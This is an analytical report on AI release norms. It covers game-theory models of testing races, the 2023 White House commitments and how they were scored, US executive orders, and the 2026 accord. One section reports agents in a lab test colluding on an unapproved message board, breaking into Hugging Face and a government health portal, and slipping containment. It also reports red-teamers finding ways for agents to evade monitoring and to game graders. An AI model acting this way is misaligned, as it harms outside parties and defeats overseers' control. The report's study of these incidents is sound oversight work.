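# When looser AI release norms were tightened again: cases and mechanisms

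## How release norms loosen, and what counts as tightening them

A release norm is what AI developers commonly treat as required before and at the release of a model, dataset or product. It covers how long a company tests a new system, whether it pays outsiders to attack the system, which outputs it blocks, whether people can download the model or only use it through the company's own service, and how much the company publishes about the risks. In some places the law now settles part of this. The rest is custom, and a company's customs depend a good deal on what its rivals do without penalty.

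Competition can loosen such a norm. One firm ships with less testing or weaker filters and gains users without losing anything. Its rivals decide that their own caution is costing them money, and follow. A ratchet is a process like this, in which one firm's looser practice becomes the standard for its rivals and the change does not reverse by itself. Practices can loosen only as far as the floor, which is the least careful practice a firm can follow without losing customers, partners or legal permission. Floors are often unwritten, but *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a legislature set one as a minimum waiting period. No developer could use a new version of a covered model in-house, except to test its safety, until at least 10 days after filing a digital fingerprint of it with an auditor. The wait might later rise to 90 days.

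### From staged release to days of testing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called this an experiment in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). By May it was calling the method staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and pausing to study the effects of each. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from the dataset LAION-5B. The licence described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made users responsible for ethical use, and users could adjust the safety filter. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and testing before launch got shorter. Some 50 outside experts spent six months testing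 GPT-4, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). In the spring of 2025, testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

A series of increasingly loose releases is a ratchet only if developers loosened their norms because rivals had, and the evidence for that is uneven. Before Stable Diffusion came out, Google had withheld the code and a public demo of its image generator, citing the risk of misuse (Google Research, *Imagen*), and OpenAI was admitting users to its generator DALL·E in batches, at first 200 people and then 1,000 a week. OpenAI dropped the waiting list about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) credits filters that had become better at rejecting sexual and violent requests. That may well be the reason, but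 the timing also fits a response to a new competitor, which anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run at home, as Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*.

The link is easier to see for chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) drew on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Meta staff were sharing memos that urged faster approvals, and Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. The sources for the o3 story likewise attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. The length of testing is a crude measure of care, since better tools can do in a week what once took a month, but people involved in the o3 tests also described them as less thorough and short of resources.

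Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told the Inquirer that Google had been slow because it had too little to gain from risking its reputation. A Google employee added that OpenAI, as a newer company, had "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents and could get away with more. If they are right, the norm could loosen without anyone at Google changing their mind about the dangers, because ChatGPT gave the company more to gain from a release. Simple arithmetic can capture that change in payoffs.

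### Two firms and a testing schedule

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that careful development can be a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to do better by cutting corners. Suppose two firms have comparable models nearly ready, and each can either test for a long time or cut its testing short. The figures are invented and represent each firm's expected profit.

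| | Firm B tests long | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests long | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 14 |
| Firm A cuts testing | A 14, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

If firm B runs long tests, firm A earns 10 by doing the same and 14 by cutting its tests short. If B cuts its tests short, A earns 4 by running long tests and 7 by cutting them short. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 7 when both could have had 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even if A believes B's pledge to run long tests, A still earns 14 by cutting and only 10 by matching B.

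Cutting testing gains a firm 4 against a careful rival and 3 against a careless one, so an expected penalty above 4 for cutting makes long testing the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty below 3 doesn't change either firm's choice. With a penalty between 3 and 4, one firm cuts and the other does better to stick with long testing.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance that a firm has to pay it. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed 40, which is four times what a firm earns when both firms comply. With a 50% chance, it only needs to exceed 8. A regulator that can't raise fines can get the same effect by raising the chance of catching violations.

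This version again has no penalty and changes one number. A firm that cuts testing while its rival tests long now earns 9 instead of 14, perhaps because some large customers refuse to buy from it. Long testing is now better against a careful rival, 10 to 9, but cutting is still better against a careless one, 7 to 4. So there are two stable outcomes, both firms careful or both careless, and neither firm gains by switching on its own. This is called a Stag Hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

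Here a promise can be enough. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will test long. A's average payoff is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from testing long and 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from cutting, so testing long is better once *p* passes 75%. A pledge that raises A's confidence from 60% to 80% therefore changes what A does, without any fine. Small sanctions are also more effective here. An expected penalty of 1 for cutting, which is useless when the lone cutter earns 14, lowers the confidence A needs from 75% to 50%.

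The pledge does have to be credible, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as other actors believing that whoever made the commitment will follow through. That gets harder as the field grows. Suppose a single defector is enough to leave a careful firm with 4, and A has three rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep its word. The chance that all three do is 73%, short of the 75% that A needs. Some developers plan for defection with a written adjustment clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar ones. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny in the United States may also deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, which would let them check on one another.

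### Which game the companies are in

The case for promises depends on whether the only developer to cut testing earns about 14 or about 9. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. Release testing has elements of both, since it is a safe practice but each week of it takes a week off a developer's lead. Askell and colleagues concede that a lead may bring little advantage, because latecomers can learn from the front-runner's research and often do better. They intend their analysis for markets where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

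In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, arguing that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' testimony deserves some weight, though it is also convenient for a competitor to believe it had no choice.

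When a firm meets the same rivals at every release, cutting testing now can reduce its later payoffs. Suppose two firms both test at length until one cuts its testing short, after which both do so for good. The first to cut gets a payoff of 14 once and 7 at every later release, compared with 10 at every release if both keep testing at length. Lengthy testing is then worthwhile if a firm values its next release at least 57% as much as the present one. If the rival notices only after two releases, the cutter gets 14 twice and the threshold rises to 76%, so secrecy about testing can undo cooperation that would otherwise hold.

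Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a fuller model of development speed rather than testing length. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk deters them as a fine would. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. In between, racing and restraint are both possible, much as in the Stag Hunt. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

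All of this assumes that the companies would prefer a world where everyone is careful, and they might not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players each earn 2 a round, while two careful ones each earn 1. Over a whole race, careful play earns 59 and reckless play earns 68, before accounting for the chance of losing everything. Recklessness is worse for the players only when that chance exceeds about 13%. If most of the harm from a badly tested model falls on outsiders, the firms' own chance of ruin may stay below such a threshold. They would then have no common interest for a pledge to protect, and someone else would have to penalise recklessness.

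### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each attempt at tightening, from the White House pledges of 2023 to the certification of aircraft.

1. What was looser before?
2. What changed in conduct, and not only on paper?
3. Did the laggards move?
4. Did the change hold when a rival defected or politics turned?
5. What caused it?

Norms can tighten on paper, through a new promise, policy or law, even if no one behaves differently, or in conduct, through an observable change in what firms test, withhold, disclose or block. The two can differ widely even when the speakers are sincere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026, while senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly warning about the race, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for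 mandatory outside audits.

This report treats laggards, the firms whose practice is looser than that of most of their rivals, as a separate question because penalties rarely fall evenly. In the earlier game, a firm that cuts testing alone earns 14. If an established company would lose 5 in reputation by cutting and a newcomer would lose nothing, the established company would test long whatever its rival did. The newcomer would cut and earn 14, leaving the established company with 4. A tightening that binds only firms with a reputation to lose can therefore make the norm look healthy while pressure to loosen it builds.

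Cause is the hardest of the five to establish because a company will usually have a respectable explanation for a change that also suited it, as with DALL·E's waiting list. The candidate mechanisms follow.

- Public pledge: a firm promises openly, which can raise its rivals' confidence but does not by itself make cutting cost more.
- Published scoring: outsiders grade the firms side by side, so that customers and staff can see who cut.
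- Buyer or distributor refusal: customers, app stores or hosting companies decline to carry the product, and the 14 shrinks.
- Disclosure law: firms must publish what they do, which raises the chance of catching one that cuts.
- Liability: people whom a product has harmed can sue, if they can trace the harm to it.
- Criminal law: prosecutors can charge a firm or the people who run it, and a prison term is hard to budget for.
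- Licence or market access: a regulator can keep the product off the market, which takes away the option of cutting altogether.

Several of these can serve as a backstop, a sanction that someone outside the industry can apply if self-regulation fails. Askell and colleagues suspect that self-regulation may need one to succeed. They also think outside pressure is a large part of why drug companies, which have strong incentives to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and the market have together raised the minimum level of safety in that industry.

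In some of the cases, a government or an industry set a minimum standard where none had existed. These cases can show that a mechanism changes what firms do, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can reverse a loosened norm. Once a norm has loosened, firms have built their products and release calendars around the looser practice, so tightening takes away something they already have.

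## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House to test their most powerful new AI models for dangers, protect them from theft and publish more about them. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ChatGPT had been released less than eight months earlier, and Google and Meta had since looked for ways to approve their own products faster. The pledge carried no penalty for breaking it, and the Biden administration presented it as a stopgap. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called it "a first step" in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* and said officials had hurried because the technology was moving fast.

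Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Stability AI's signature is notable because the company had released Stable Diffusion so freely. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records Apple's signature in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI never signed. Sources later blamed competitors, including xAI, for the rushed testing of OpenAI's o3.

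### What the companies promised

Four of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) directly concern how a company releases a model. One is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find out how it can go wrong. The companies promised to do this in-house and with independent experts for every major release, with particular attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, bias and whether a model could copy itself. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer's permission. The companies would restrict staff access, store the weights securely and watch for insiders who might leak them.

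The companies committed to rewarding outsiders who found flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes. They also committed to publishing a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities and limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.

The other four commitments have less to do with release. The companies agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made images and audio, and research social harms such as bias. They also agreed to build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they were probably already planning to do.

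Where the release commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out this limit within days, quoting the accompanying document (CNAS, 2023). If a company released a new model about as powerful as GPT-4, the commitments would not require the company to red-team it. In a ratchet, some of the pressure to release quickly comes from firms that are catching up, and the July commitments did not cover their models.

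For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied the duties to any model stronger than the signing company's own best, so a smaller developer couldn't avoid them by releasing models weaker than OpenAI's. But the new text also added qualifications. Companies had to pay attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming had to be consistent with their contracts.

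Neither version set any numerical requirements. A company could choose how long to test, how many outside testers to invite and what to do if they found something alarming. A company that cut testing from six months to one week could still keep this promise, so it gave rivals little reason to expect longer tests. The commitment on weights addressed theft and leaks, but it let a company publish its weights after considering the security risks, so Stability AI could sign and keep offering downloads.

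White House officials conceded in July 2023 that some companies had carried out some of the commitments before making them, and most already did red-teaming in-house, KTVZ reported. What was new was that all seven companies agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, though OpenAI had already done this with GPT-4.

### Scoring the sixteen signatories

The White House created no system for checking what the companies did. Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the fullest attempt to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025). They used the pledge's own wording to break the eight commitments into 30 indicators, then scored all 16 companies yes or no on each.

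A company earned a point if its own public documents showed well enough that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched for documents by hand, supplemented by an AI search tool, and stopped at the end of 2024. They didn't count leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of them scored every case separately, giving a source and a quotation for each, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 cases. All four researchers then discussed the remaining cases until they settled on a score. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

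OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 out of 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average score is 53.3% in the results section of the paper published in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 54% in its abstract, and 52% in Wang and colleagues' preprint.

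| Commitment | Points available | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Security of weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | Average 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
| Public reports on models | 7 | All 16 reported capabilities; all but Apple named inappropriate uses |
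| Information sharing | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Watermarking | 4 | Average 92%, but half the companies made no images or audio to mark |
| Research on social risks | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

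The four release commitments account for 15 of the 30 points, and seven of those 15 are for publishing information about a model. A company could earn many of them by writing thorough documentation. It also had commercial reasons to document at least its models' capabilities, since customers want to know what a model can do.

Security of weights was the weakest area. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The paper also contains a higher average for this commitment, 22.9%, but that must be a mistake, because with 11 zeros and no score above 67%, the average can't exceed 21%.

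### Silent compliance and generous points

A zero on weight security means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Apart from the promise to publish reports on models, the pledge didn't require companies to tell the public how they were complying, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security in particular. Some signatories also do little model development, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a promise to guard weights made little sense for them. The scores therefore probably understate what the companies did on security, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

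The scores may overstate companies' compliance on testing. A company that red-teamed for a week earned the same point as one that did so for six months. OpenAI had full marks for red-teaming. Yet it had rushed internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into one week, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. The scoring left out press reports, so none of this could have lowered OpenAI's score.

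Bug bounties raise the same difficulty. OpenAI received both points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised the programme, in Transformer in July 2024, for excluding problems with the models themselves. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI may have widened its programme later that year. However, Stein-Perlman also thought the commitment was worded so loosely that a bounty excluding many model problems would arguably comply. In that case, OpenAI could deserve both the points and the criticism.

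The two assessments are more consistent on red-teaming. Stein-Perlman saw no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the pledge names. Meta answered that it did test for autonomous hacking ability, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Five months later, Wang and colleagues still found only two companies with tests for the pledge's full list of dangers.

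### Did the pledge change anything?

A high score is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because nobody scored the same companies in 2022. OpenAI would have earned its point for outside red-teaming before it signed. The differences between companies don't show that the pledge worked either. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the early signatories' business practices. That would make sense if the White House had written the text with those seven companies in mind.

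Of the companies that signed in July, Inflection scored 37%, the same as Stability AI, while the other six all scored at least 67%. One company can't prove much, but early signing alone evidently didn't produce a good score. Stability AI scored zero for weight security, and without an earlier overall score to compare with its 37%, there is no way to tell whether it became more careful after it signed.

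Later promises covering the same practices make it even harder to credit any one commitment. Anthropic kept a web page that matched its practices to its voluntary commitments. An archived copy links its outside testing to an international code from the G7 and two pledges made in Seoul, while the White House pledge appears only in the list at the end. Anthropic may have had all four in mind, or none of them, since it had its own reasons to test.

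Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that companies may have kept commitments without disclosing it. They argue that the promises were public, that the companies profess support for transparency, and that each company controls its own score by choosing what to disclose. Outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they can't verify. For weight security, at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

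They also show the weakness of letting companies judge their own compliance. Meta considered that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models that any customer could read. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems, and neither claim earned a point.

This is a convincing argument about how to write a pledge, but the scores still don't measure conduct, as one of the paper's own recommendations shows. Under it, signatories would publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, partly so that the public can learn whether they did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. The paper also recommends that future pledges define what evidence would count as compliance and fit the duties to each company's business. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord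 to 'self-police' AI development* that a new voluntary accord from September 2026 provides for external auditors.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the executive order

A lasting institution did follow the pledge. One of the commitments was to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards, and within a week of signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Four rivals are unlikely to have organized it in a few days. They had probably planned it during the talks with the White House, so the commitment may have described an existing plan as much as it caused the forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

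The forum publishes technical reports on safety practices, and its founders helped set up a fund for independent safety research that started with $10 million. It also gives members somewhere to exchange information about risks. In the scoring by Wang and colleagues, only seven of the 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a body that does this, mostly through the forum. The forum's six members averaged 74% overall and the ten other companies 41%, so the forum brought together the companies that already disclosed the most. Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency had set up, earned the rest a separate point for joining a forum, but Wang and colleagues weren't sure that consortium members shared any information about risks.

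Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had more force than the voluntary commitments. The administration was already drafting it when the September group signed, and the White House later described it as building on the companies' commitments. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to impose a reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models had done in red-team tests.

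For those developers, the order turned parts of the pledge into a legal obligation. A company that skipped its tests would have had nothing to report, and officials could have noticed, whereas a company that failed to publish its test results under the pledge broke only a promise. The change was still limited, because the order set no standard that a model had to meet before release. The required reports also went to the government and not to the public, so they didn't help customers or rivals compare companies' testing.

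President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than 15 months after it was issued. Congress hadn't written the reporting duty into statute, so the president could end it alone. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation didn't undo the voluntary commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the main federal attempt at such regulation was now gone.

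### After the change of president

Amazon and Anthropic both said after the inauguration that they were keeping to the pledge. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, had written to the signatories in December 2024 to ask about their progress. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon on 28 January, wrote that the company was still investing in safety and security in line with the commitments, and mentioned red-teaming, work with other companies and watermarks. Google sent the center an update on each commitment on 17 January, three days before Biden left office, so its reply can't show how it reacted to the new government.

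In early March 2025 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, noticed that the White House commitments were no longer on the web page where Anthropic tracked its promises. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The article also reports that several unnamed technology companies had confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments were unchanged.

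These statements are some evidence of commitment, since the companies could have dropped the pledge with few political consequences once the administration that had asked for it was gone. But making them took little effort. Amazon didn't have to submit its tests to anyone to support its answer, and Anthropic could restore a passage on a web page without changing how it released a model. The Midas Project could spot the missing passage because the page was public, but it had no comparable way to notice if a company had halved the time it spent on testing.

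## The United States in 2026: government review, agent break-ins and a new accord

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the government. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology could still examine each company's major models before and after release. But the agreements left out other frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process through which developers can let the government test models with strong hacking abilities before release.

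This was a marked change for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow AI down. The law firm Lewis Brisbois, in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, attributed the change to new frontier models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had in April become the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, responded to the order by warning that the next models would be more dangerous than Mythos, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. The order's contents also suggest that hacking was the main worry. Much of it concerns defending government networks, and it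 set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

### Up to thirty days

The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for coverage. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose some of these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Staged release, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-2 in 2019, was now federal policy, though participation was voluntary.

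Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave officials two days would still be within the order's terms. The order doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit.

Biden's order had been stricter about participation, requiring developers to report on any model trained with more than a publicly stated amount of computing. If the developer agrees, Trump's order gives officials the model itself rather than the developer's account of its tests, which is a better way to find problems. Trump's order is also narrower, since it does not cover a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that major developers might decline to participate, that the criteria might be too narrow and that the review might be too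 short. The order provided no new money, and the service thought it left unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

An earlier version of the order called for a longer review. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had already invited top AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump then postponed the signing, objecting to "certain aspects" of the text. The postponement reportedly followed calls from the former White House AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

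Mitchell describes the May draft as broader, while Lennett calls it nearly identical to the final order. Both are partly right, because the order kept the scheme almost intact but shortened the testers' access. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The signed order added the Commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, and it allowed 30 days of access, where the draft had allowed up to 90 and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

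Officials had until 1 August to design the benchmark and the detailed framework for companies. They produced a framework but didn't publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The threshold is also secret, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify for review or which companies have skipped it. Developers may not know whether their competitors are giving officials a month for the review. If they don't, they have less reason to do so themselves, unless they can run their own tests in the same month and lose no time.

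### Voluntary on paper

Developers may have had less choice in practice than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions in its July briefing that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

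If that is right, the government had tightened conduct more than it had the written rules. The power to take a model off the market is also much stronger than anything in the 2023 pledge. A company would probably accept a month's delay to avoid an indefinite suspension.

Nobody outside the government could say what the standard was. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its unpredictable oversight of new models. The announcement from Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), called the administration's recent responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". The senators were political opponents of the administration, but their complaint fits what is known about the classified threshold. An unpredictable sanction can frighten a developer into caution, but it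 can't easily create a norm, because developers don't know how to avoid it or whether a rival will get the same treatment. A later official could also stop using it.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed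 in August that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

Anthropic also described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta disclosed a testing incident too. OpenAI's agents had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

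These disclosures are themselves a form of tightening, since a company could have kept some of the incidents quiet. They also make the companies hard to compare, because a developer that reports many incidents may have worse control over its agents or may just look harder and publish more of what it finds.

The break-ins showed that testing a model can itself cause harm, as it did at Hugging Face. Most of the measures discussed so far are based on the assumption that the danger begins when a company lets customers use a model, so that a longer test is safer. The government review in the June order wouldn't necessarily have helped, because officials might see a model only in the last 30 days before its release to partners, when the developer has already been testing it for some time. Even the proposed 10-day wait before in-house use makes an exception for safety testing, which would presumably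 include a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI needed to isolate the agents better and monitor them more closely while they were working.

Competition may have contributed to the lapse, but the evidence is indirect. Months before the first break-ins, OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Competition gives executives an obvious motive to dismiss such concerns, but executives at monopolies sometimes ignore warnings too, so the investigation doesn't establish that OpenAI was copying a looser rival.

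### What OpenAI changed

The clearest change in conduct after July was in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system with deep access to the company. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the system as it stood on 21 July. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they began. In these runs, a grading system rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so they are a likely place for the model to learn to exploit the grader.

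By October OpenAI was monitoring every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This change was more specific than most that followed the White House pledge. Outsiders had documented a gap, which the company then said it had closed. However, weaker models can still go unmonitored, and the monitor may miss things in the runs it covers.

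No statute had required the change. California sued over the Hugging Face attack in November, after OpenAI had announced the change, though the company's lawyers could have anticipated a lawsuit. The most likely causes are the embarrassment of the break-in and the involvement of outside testers who knew what to look for. Both are hard to reproduce deliberately. A regulator can require outside testing, but it would be reckless to rely on public embarrassment to prompt companies to act.

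Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He did not mention delaying a model in that statement. As Basu noted, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so delaying the listing would not necessarily have left it short of money. On the day the New York Times published its investigation, OpenAI was presenting products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent.

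### The accord of September 2026

That same day, 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.

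Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
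3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord's passage about hacking seems to respond to the summer's incidents, and the accord also covers training, before a model is released. But Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Leading developers also had internal controls in July, and one of those controls failed to contain the model that attacked Hugging Face. The second and third layers involve checking whether controls work, so they are more useful than the first.

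Musk's signature is the only real sign of movement by a company that had lagged behind. xAI had never joined the 2023 pledge, which the other five companies all signed that year. Eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories are not among the new six. Some of them, such as Adobe and Salesforce, may not matter much to an agreement about frontier models, but the absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more because both develop large models of their own.

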